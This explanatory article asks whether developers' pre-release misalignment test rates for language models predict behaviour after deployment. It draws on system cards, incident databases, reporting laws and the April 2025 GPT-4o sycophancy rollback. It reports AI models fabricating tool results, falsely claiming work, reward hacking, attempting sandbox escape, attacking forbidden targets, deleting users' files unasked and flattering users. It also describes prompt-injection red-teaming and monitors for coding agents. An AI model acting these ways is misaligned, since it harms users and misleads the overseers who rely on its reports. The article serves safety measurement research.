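# Do laboratory misalignment rates predict what happens in deployed AI systems?

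## What is a laboratory misalignment rate, and what would confirm it?

Before releasing a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers measure how often it does things they don't want, such as claiming to have finished work it never did, helping with a crime, or deleting files the user needed. They publish many of the results in a system card, a safety report that accompanies the release. A model's *laboratory rate* for a defined misbehaviour is the share of test runs before release in which it shows that misbehaviour. Its *field rate* is the share of real responses, conversations or tasks after release in which the same thing happens. A laboratory rate can be measured well and still predict the field rate poorly, because the tests may put the model in situations that users rarely create.

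### Which behaviour counts as misaligned

Developers who measure misalignment use the word more loosely than people do in debates about AI risk, where it often suggests a machine with goals of its own. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, track 20 categories of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. Eleven concern content that OpenAI forbids, including harassment, graphic violence, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern honesty about the model's own work, such as inventing a tool's output, falsely claiming to be working in the background, or presenting a guess as a certainty. The paper applies "misaligned" only to these nine, but it forecasts all 20 in the same way.

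None of these categories requires a plan or a hostile purpose. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a similar definition in a risk document from April 2026. It counts actions that go against Claude's constitution (its written account of how the model should behave) or that are plainly undesirable, whether the model created a risk intentionally or as a side effect. But Anthropic's list of concerns differs from OpenAI's. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers lying, reward hacking (satisfying the test or score for a task without doing what was intended), attempts to escape a sandbox (the sealed environment in which a model runs), and a tendency to go easy on text that Claude itself wrote. An overall "misalignment rate" from one company therefore can't be compared directly with one from the other.

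Some definitions depend on evidence that the user never sees. OpenAI counts a false statement as a fabricated fact only when the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, indicates that the statement is untrue. Without that reasoning, the statement would look like an ordinary mistake.

### Four kinds of test before release

The most direct approach is to write a scenario by hand that gives the model a chance to misbehave, run the model through it many times and count the bad outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simple case in which the model receives a task that would normally call for a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The testers count the final answers that fail to mention this.

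Small changes in the wording of a test's instructions can greatly change the measured rate. For the same card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put GPT-6 Astra into simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as attacks on open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Both figures are laboratory rates for one model and one kind of misbehaviour.

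Adversarial prompts are inputs that someone has picked or refined because they make models fail. Many come from deliberate attackers. For example, Anthropic tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which plants malicious instructions in material the model reads and gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Others come from ordinary use. OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts* are real user conversations, but they aren't a representative sample because OpenAI chose ones that its existing models had handled badly. It did so because, by the time it released GPT-5 in 2025, it had found that recent models scored close to perfectly on its older standard test, which made them hard to tell apart.

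In automated auditing, an investigator model talks to the model under test, trying many situations and following up on its responses, and a separate judge model scores the exchange. This can uncover behaviour that nobody has written a test for, but the result is often a score rather than a share of runs. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. If that figure is an average, it could mean that 40 sessions in 100 scored 2 and the rest scored 1, or that 4 in 100 scored 10 and the rest scored 1, which would be far more alarming. Anthropic also says that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of audit sessions.

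The remaining kind of test uses *production traffic*, the conversations and tasks that users send to a released model. In a method OpenAI calls *deployment simulation*, the developer draws past conversations at random and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Because the sample is random, common requests appear often and strange ones rarely, as they do in use. A company can also monitor its own staff's use of a model. Anthropic monitors its internal traffic, which mixes everyday use with test transcripts, and found that Claude Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

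### From a count to a rate

A misalignment rate is the number of cases that a grader (a model or a person) has labelled as showing the misbehaviour, divided by the number of cases examined. The kind of case counted is the *exposure unit*, which may be an assistant turn (one reply by the model), a conversation, a task or a user.

A small hypothetical chatbot service has 1,000 users, who hold 4,000 conversations in a week and receive 20,000 assistant turns. The grader flags 10 of those turns as bad. All ten could have gone to two users over four conversations, or ten different users could have received one each.

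| Exposure unit | Two users, four conversations | Ten users, ten conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant turn | 10 in 20,000 = 50 per 100,000 | 10 in 20,000 = 50 per 100,000 |
| Conversation | 4 in 4,000 = 100 per 100,000 | 10 in 4,000 = 250 per 100,000 |
| User | 2 in 1,000 = 200 per 100,000 | 10 in 1,000 = 1,000 per 100,000 |

The rate per turn is the same in the two weeks, but the rate per user differs by a factor of five. Converting one rate to the other therefore requires knowing how the bad turns are distributed across users. The best unit depends on the harm. For a model that encourages emotional dependence, the number of people affected seems more important than the number of messages. For invented tool results, the turn or the task is a natural choice.

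Whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario can change which model looks safer. In Anthropic's tests of computer use, where the model operates a graphical screen, Shade succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%), spread across 2 of the 14 scenarios (14%). Against Claude Opus 5 it succeeded five times (0.18%), all in one scenario (7%). Fable 5.1 therefore looks safer per attempt, but Opus 5 looks safer per scenario. Anthropic regards the difference per attempt as noise, which is reasonable with counts of two and five.

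A measured rate also depends on the grader. Williams and colleagues used versions of GPT-5 to label the final turn of each conversation, and they caution that their rates are outputs of a fixed procedure that may be imperfect. Even with a good grader, the measured rate of a rare behaviour can be misleading. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000, it would produce about 10 false flags per 100,000 turns, which is not far below the 13.7 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues measured for graphic violence when the public used GPT-5.4.

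A grader also needs a threshold for what counts as misaligned. OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4 in coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks by running commands and editing files. Level 3 is for conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Level 4 is for conduct that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests, every level 4 flag from OpenAI's monitor has been a false alarm. When OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, the monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) at level 3 or above. It flagged 13.62% at level 1 or 2, which covers lesser faults such as overstated success. Counting everything from level 1 up would therefore give a rate more than 200 times higher than counting only level 3 and above.

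### Why a test that provokes failure gives a high rate

For any misbehaviour, the field rate is a weighted sum over all the situations in which people use the model:

field rate = sum over situations of (share of real use × failure rate in that situation)

A provoking test concentrates on situations where the failure rate is high, and it leaves out the share of real use that they make up. It can estimate the failure rate in those situations quite accurately and still miss the field rate by a factor of a thousand. The figures that Williams and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 show how far apart the two can be:

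| Category | Bad responses on Challenging Prompts | Bad responses in real use, per 100,000 turns | Test rate ÷ field rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |

The last column varies across categories, so dividing the test rates by a single constant would not recover the field rates. Graphic violence was more than twice as frequent as forbidden sexual content on the test, but one-eighth as frequent in use. Help with non-violent crime no longer appeared on the test but still occurred in use. Using the test percentages as forecasts would therefore give the wrong rates and the wrong order.

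OpenAI does not present its laboratory misalignment rates as forecasts of behavior in deployment. In the system card for GPT-5.4, it warned that it had made the tests behind them difficult on purpose and that their error rates do not represent average production traffic. It repeated the warning for GPT-6 Astra. Developers can use such tests to stress a model in situations that are very unlikely in ordinary use but could cause great harm, and to compare models on the same hard cases.

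In one of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra, the testers took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and placed a second, easier target nearby, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. With production safeguards off and reasoning at its maximum, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the older model redid the same 54,218 staff tasks, the monitor flagged 0.135% at level 3 or above. The two percentages for GPT-5.6 Sol cover different behaviour, so their ratio is meaningless, but they give an idea of how much the setting matters. Astra's zero needs the same care as a high rate, because OpenAI notes that it covers two planted services in unusually difficult exercises and so is limited evidence about other tasks.

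### Three marks for a forecast

Confirming a laboratory rate as a forecast requires measuring the rate in deployment in the same way. Williams and colleagues first finalise their list of misbehaviours and the graders' instructions, then forecast a rate for each category. After release, they run the same graders on production traffic and score the forecast on coverage, direction and calibration.

Coverage is whether the list of misbehaviours tested before release included every important kind that appeared afterwards. The list for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, missed one. The model sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, a habit that OpenAI named "calculator hacking". A model could have passed every test on the list and still had this habit. Coverage is also the hardest criterion to confirm, because a failure that occurs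 once in ten million conversations will probably be absent from a sample of a million, whether the developer draws the sample before or after release.

A forecast gets the direction right if it correctly predicts whether a rate will rise or fall from one model to the next. This may be the most useful thing to know when deciding whether to release a model, since the usual alternative is to keep the older one in service. A test designed to provoke bad behaviour can get the direction right even if it isn't meant to estimate the size of the rate in use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hateful responses rose both on Challenging Prompts, from 2.1% to 5.7%, and in real use, from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 turns. But the same test got the direction wrong for help with violent crime, which rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the test and fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 turns in use.

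*Calibration* is how closely the forecast rate matches the realised rate in size. It is measured by the *error factor*, the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of a true rate of 10 per 100,000, for which forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. A ratio is suitable because rates vary so much between behaviours. A miss of 10 per 100,000 hardly matters for a behaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 turns, but it is a large error for one that occurs twice.

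Williams and colleagues call calibration the most ambitious of the three marks, because a forecast that gets the rates right would also get the direction of change right. That is true only when the actual change is larger than the forecast's error. For sexual content, replayed conversations predicted a fall from 100.3 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 92.1 with GPT-5.4, but the rate in use rose from 88.7 to 110.2. The predicted direction was wrong even though the GPT-5.4 forecast was off by a factor of only 1.2. For extremist content, the replays correctly predicted a rise, from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, but the rate in use rose to 4.6, about three and a half times the forecast.

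## Do laboratory tests and incident reports count the same behaviour?

Scoring a forecast requires knowing how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, and few companies publish that rate. The public instead has lists of *incidents*, reported events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A laboratory grader labels what the model did, whereas an incident is listed only if somebody noticed the harm or near miss and made it public. Frequent news reports of deleted files therefore don't, by themselves, contradict tests in which a model hardly ever deleted files.

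Williams and colleagues grade ChatGPT conversations without considering what the user did next, so an invented search result counts the same whether the user ignored it or used it to plan a budget. Incident databases include many events that a misalignment test would not count. For example, when a criminal clones a voice to trick someone into handing over their savings, the voice software may have worked exactly as its maker intended. The two kinds of record overlap only where a model's misbehaviour harmed or nearly harmed someone and was reported.

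### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of news stories, court filings and similar documents about harm from AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The system is implicated if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. A near harm is one that something outside the system prevented, as when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the database's editors would usually leave the event out. They also leave out errors that never get beyond a private draft, along with benchmark failures and errors confined to testing, which are what laboratory rates count.

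The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines incidents differently. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for actual harm, including harm to health, property, legal rights and critical infrastructure, and "hazard" for an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. A near miss is therefore a hazard in the OECD's monitor but an incident in the other collection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition that includes near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

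Legal definitions are narrower. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction. This is roughly the closest legal equivalent to a category used in laboratory tests, but a company has to report such behaviour only if it results in one of the listed harms.

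The EU AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties, which differ in status. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must tell national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of a serious incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a law the EU passed in July 2026 postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so the duty covers none.

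Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which enforces the Act for such models. The office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is uncertain how many incidents the duty will cover. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

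Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the definition covers outcomes: death or bodily injury after a model's weights are stolen or its developer loses control of it, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. One clause covers conduct. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The clause exempts evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, so deception counted in a laboratory misalignment rate would not be reportable.

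### One deleted folder under each scheme

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clear a project's temporary files. The agent does so, but it also deletes a folder of the user's notes without being asked. The user has no backup, discovers the loss the next day and complains to the agent in the same conversation.

| Scheme | Does the deletion count? | Label | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor for coding agents | Yes, whether or not the notes mattered | Misaligned action, probably level 3 of 4 | Task |
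| AI Incident Database | Yes, if a public source documents the loss | AI incident | Event |
| OECD monitor | Yes, if news outlets cover it | AI incident (harm to property) | Cluster of news articles |
| *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* | Yes | Harm event | Event |
| EU AI Act | Almost certainly not | None, unless the harm to property is "serious" | Event |
| California's SB 53 | No | None | Event |

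Something went wrong according to each of the first four rows, but their counts would still differ. OpenAI's monitor would flag the deletion on the day it happened. The database and the OECD's monitor would probably not record it, since a user losing a folder of notes rarely makes the news.

The deletion doesn't qualify as a reportable incident under the EU's rules. An ordinary coding agent isn't among the high-risk uses, and losing one folder seems far from serious harm. The European Commission proposes to treat damage to property as serious when the property can no longer serve its purpose and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price. The deleted notes can't serve their purpose, but nobody bought them, so the price test can't be applied. The same kind of act could be reportable in another setting. The Commission's draft lists the permanent loss of patient data as an example of irreversible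 disruption. If an agent in a hospital's high-risk system wiped such records and seriously disrupted care, its provider would have two days to report it.

Whether the deletion enters the incident records depends on details that don't change its laboratory label. If the user had kept their own backup, the database's editors could treat the event as near harm, because something outside the system prevented the loss. If the agent's built-in undo button restored the folder, the editors would usually leave the event out. The OECD would probably call both cases hazards. If the agent deleted the folder in a sealed test environment, the laboratory rate would rise, but incident databases would have nothing to record.

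Incident counts can also miss the scale of a failure. If the agent did this to 1,000 users in a week, the field rate per task would be 1,000 divided by the number of tasks that week, but a news story about those users might produce only one incident record. Atherton and McGregor allow separate records for events with their own victims, dates or consequences, but they tell editors not to create one for every item in a series. That is sensible for a searchable archive, but it means the number of records isn't a reliable measure of the number of failures.

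### Why a count of incidents has no denominator

Testers can calculate a misalignment rate because they choose how many runs to do, but incident records don't include a comparable total. The AI Incident Database cites aviation as an industry that learns from its accidents, with deaths per passenger mile down 81-fold since 1970. Without the mileage, nobody could tell whether a year with more crashes had more dangerous flying or just more flying. For AI, the equivalent would be the number of tasks or conversations each model handled, and the companies hold those figures.

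Even a company that knew its own traffic could not read a failure rate off the incident list, because several things affect the number of reports at once:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that cause harm × share of harms that someone reports

A laboratory test is meant to forecast only the failure rate. A hypothetical agent shows how much the other factors can change the total. For brevity, the table combines the last two shares into one.

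| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 40 million |
| Unrequested deletions per 100,000 tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Unrequested deletions | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share that become public reports | 0.5% | 1% |
| Public reports | 10 | 40 |

The agent's rate of harm per task halved, but reports quadrupled. Growth in use explains part of the rise, and publicity explains the rest. After a story about a deleted folder is widely shared, other users know that their own stories are worth posting, and journalists know what to look for. The share of harms that people report is also the hardest of these numbers to measure, because a company can count its tasks but not the users who lost something and told nobody.

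Comparisons between companies fail for similar reasons. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent prominent companies, spectacular events, rich countries and English-language reporting, and to miss harms inside private organisations. They add that a company's high count may only reflect a broad range of products. Editors can also change the totals by merging two entries for the same company, even when no new incident has occurred. They therefore warn researchers against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator.

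The incident count, which is the numerator of any deployment rate, also has problems. The OECD builds its incident monitor from news articles. Software groups the articles into events, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The pipeline adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, so a story that runs for weeks can be counted more than once. The OECD reports an average of about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one part of its account of the monitor and about 30 in another.

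An incident record may also not show which model was involved. A laboratory rate applies to one version of a model with particular settings, but news stories usually give a product name, and companies replace the model behind a product while keeping the name. Matching an incident from a news story to a rate in a system card can therefore be guesswork, even when the story is accurate.

### Failures that nobody reports

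When a model states an uncertain answer as fact, the answer can become an incident only if the user acts on it, is harmed, discovers that it was wrong, traces the harm to the model and tells someone. Most wrong answers don't meet all these conditions. Under the database's rules, an incorrect answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error or an "issue" (a hazard with no event attached), so the database would exclude the great majority of such answers even if every user reported them.

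Whether a fabrication is counted as an incident can depend on what the user does with it. When a chatbot invents a court case, the database counts an incident if a lawyer cites the case in a filing, but normally not if the lawyer checks the draft and deletes the citation. The model's behaviour is the same either way, and a grader that looks for fabricated facts would label both responses, as long as the model's reasoning identified the case as invented.

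Incident lists are weakest on the behaviours that OpenAI calls misaligned, since most of those concern honesty about the model's own work. The owner of a deleted database will notice the loss, but a user may never learn that a model falsely claimed to have run a search or a test, because the claim leaves no visible damage. A lack of reported incidents is therefore very weak evidence that such false claims are rare.

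A single well-documented incident of a kind nobody tested for can still show that the tests were incomplete, however much the system was used. It can also refute a claim that something never happens. But one incident can't show whether a forecast of 10 per 100,000 should have been 5 or 50, and a trend in reports can't show whether the rate rose or fell unless use and reporting held steady.

### Searching for trouble through users' reactions

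A company can also search its production traffic for failures that nobody has reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI used on past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. Reasoning models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then assess whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused it. Other prompts group the findings into themes. The models receive no list of misbehaviours to look for, so the method can find kinds of failure that no test covers.

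Conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. The judges also found problems that users seemed not to have noticed. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but it was unclear whether to remove some cells or whole rows. The model wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all their data. Sheahan classes this case, which resembles that of the deleted folder, as a minor violation and notes that it would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint.

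The result is useful, but a factor of two is a modest signal. Suppose that users' moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and that violations occur in 2% of those conversations and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, the 5,000 with worsening moods would contain 100 violations and the other 95,000 would contain 950, or about 90% of the total. Searching the conversations of unhappy users can find new kinds of failure faster than random sampling, but it would miss most violations. It would probably do worst on behaviour that users enjoy, such as flattery.

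Sheahan offers two checks on the judges. First, their findings reproduced known differences between models, for example that GPT-5's tone was less colloquial than GPT-4o's and that it made fewer untrue statements. Second, newer judges did better on a test set labelled by human experts. GPT-5 beat o3, and o3 beat o1, both at spotting real problems without false alarms and at judging how severe they were. The match with known differences suggests that the judges can detect real differences between models. It is weaker evidence that they catch the unknown failures the method is meant to find, because there is no independent list of those to compare with.

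Unlike an incident database, this search covers conversations that OpenAI holds in full, including those in which nothing went wrong. The company could therefore run the same judges on the unhappy conversations and on a random sample, using the first to look for new categories and the second to estimate how common each one is.

### What a shared record would contain

Laboratory runs and incidents could go into one table if people recorded what the model did separately from what happened as a result. The entries below use the deleted folder as an example.

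| Field | Entry for the deleted folder | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Deleted files outside the request | Same label as in the laboratory test |
| What the user allowed | Clearing temporary files only | Separates misbehaviour from a bad instruction |
| Outcome | Permanent loss of notes | Lets legal and public schemes apply their own thresholds |
| What limited the harm | Nothing; no backup | Separates luck from a working safeguard |
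| How it came to light | User's complaint the next day | Shows which failures the record is likely to miss |
| Setting | Production, staff use or test | Keeps test runs out of field rates |
| Model version, tools and safeguards | As deployed that day | Ties the event to a particular laboratory rate |
| Exposure | All tasks by that version in the same period | Supplies the denominator |

The AI Incident Database already has some of these fields. One set of its classifications covers whether an event caused harm or was a near miss, and how likely it is to have been deliberate. Of the 100 incidents that coders classified, 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Coders classified 72 as accidents and 4 as deliberate or expected, and the intent was unclear in the other 24. Public reports often don't contain enough information to fill in even these basic fields, and they would almost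 never include the model version or the exposure.

The company that runs the model has most of the cases missing from incident reports in its logs. It would have to apply the test's definition of the conduct to support tickets too. If a deletion counts as misaligned in a test but as "user error" in a ticket, any forecast based on the test will look too high. The company would also have to record harmless cases, such as an unrequested deletion of a folder that the user restored within a minute, even though these would never reach an incident database or a regulator.

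## Why did checks before release miss the sycophancy of GPT-4o in April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without any launch test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users against the facts or their interests. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI therefore had no laboratory rate to compare with the model's behavior after release. It did measure sycophancy before its next major release, GPT-5, and published a laboratory figure beside one from real use, which few developers have done.

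### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's fullest account of the episode is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. OpenAI rolled out the new version on 24 and 25 April and spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback.

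Users began complaining right away, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

The rollback did not remove the behaviour. It restored a version from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included that version, had made the model too sycophantic. In March, Altman had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

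### What each check could detect

Most of OpenAI's checks came out well. Its offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. They "generally looked good", but OpenAI later judged that they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and a model can give unearned praise to users who mean no harm. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

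OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the version OpenAI went on to release and were more likely to come back to it daily. The tests involved real users making real requests, so the sample was more realistic than anything in a laboratory. But OpenAI was counting thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise. If a grader had labelled a random sample of the same responses for sycophancy, the tests could have produced a sycophancy rate.

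Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI weighed the testers' impression against favourable numbers and launched the update.

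OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy, whereas GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking" had no name before it appeared. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section on sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own test and researching emotional reliance when it released the update, but neither effort was yet part of its launch process.

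A test might still not have stopped the release. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, asks what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and the answer isn't obvious. Developers usually compare a new model with the one it replaces, and the older model was sycophantic too, so the increase might have looked modest. A test could also have missed the effect of the system prompt. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes an OpenAI employee saying that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A leaked copy told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. If that message contributed to the sycophancy, a test of the model without it would have given too low a rate.

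### The suspected cause in training

OpenAI traces the problem mainly to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

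If this explanation is right, the A/B tests were less independent of the model's training than they seemed. Users' ratings had helped train the model, and OpenAI used similar ratings, among other measures, to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well in those tests.

### The paired figures for GPT-5

OpenAI built sycophancy tests for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and trained the model against the behaviour. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-main, the fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, with the most recent GPT-4o. In a laboratory test using a fixed set of messages that resemble production traffic and could elicit a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main 0.052, a fall of 64%. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with gpt-5-main for free users and 75% less prevalent for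 paid users.

The test agrees well with real use. Going by the test, GPT-5's rate of sycophancy should have been 36% of GPT-4o's. In real use, it was 31% of GPT-4o's rate for free users and 25% for paid users. Multiplying GPT-4o's rate in real use by 0.36 would therefore have overestimated GPT-5's rate by a factor of about 1.2 for free users and 1.4 for paid users.

OpenAI does not say whether the same grader produced both figures, and it describes the laboratory result in two different ways. The system card reports a score, while the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), reports a share of replies, which fell "from 14.5% to less than 6%" on prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. An average score of 0.145 could mean that 14.5% of replies were fully sycophantic, or that 29% were half as sycophantic. If the figure is an average, it could have fallen because the flattery became milder,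 even if it occurred just as often.

OpenAI had a grader score GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. If a similar grader produced the published figures, training might have reduced the kinds of flattery that this grader detects but not others. Both figures would then understate the sycophancy that users experience, while still agreeing with each other.

Evidence from other graders suggests that the improvement was real. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user in 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, mania and pseudo-science. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT and graded each response. ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour as ChatGPT-5. Negative behaviour included sycophancy, harmful advice, escalation and the reinforcement of delusions. ChatGPT-5 was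 less sycophantic, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The study is small, with 14 conversations for each model and interface, and its two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across behaviours).

Kirgis and colleagues also ran the conversations through the API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour there as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less than it did in ChatGPT. As a result, GPT-4o showed roughly six times as much negative behaviour as GPT-5 through the API, compared with three times as much in ChatGPT. An outside tester using the API would have correctly found that GPT-5 behaved better, but would have greatly overstated the improvement that ChatGPT's users saw.

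The date of a test can matter as much as the interface. In mid-August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour through the API. In early October, the same endpoint showed the reverse. An update that OpenAI deployed to ChatGPT on 3 October may explain some of the change, if the endpoint had received it by then.

### The October 2025 update on sensitive conversations

That update was meant to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in production traffic, the model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% less often for mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania, 65% less often for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less often for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

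The accompanying test scores show larger improvements in two of the three areas. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on the mental health test and from 50.7% to 97.6% on the emotional reliance test. For self-harm, OpenAI's announcement reports a rise from 77% to 91% on more than 1,000 hard conversations. The table converts these scores into percentage falls in the failure rate and sets them beside the field estimates. The error factor shows how far off a forecaster would have been after applying the test's percentage fall to the old field rate.

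| Behaviour | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in failures in real use | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, free users (GPT-4o to GPT-5) | 64% | 69% | 1.2 |
| Sycophancy, paid users (GPT-4o to GPT-5) | 64% | 75% | 1.4 |
| Self-harm (August to October) | 61% | 65% | 1.1 |
| Mental health (August to October) | 90% | 65% | 3.4 |
| Emotional reliance (August to October) | 95% | about 80% | about 4 |

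The tests predicted the right direction of change in every row, but for mental health and emotional reliance they showed a much larger improvement than occurred in use. A 65% fall leaves 35% of the failures, compared with 10% after a 90% fall.

Selection probably explains part of this gap. Like Challenging Prompts, both new tests consist of cases that existing models had handled badly, and OpenAI ran them on the August version retrospectively. A new model would tend to do better on cases chosen because older models had failed them, even without any general improvement, and the gain would be smaller on ordinary traffic.

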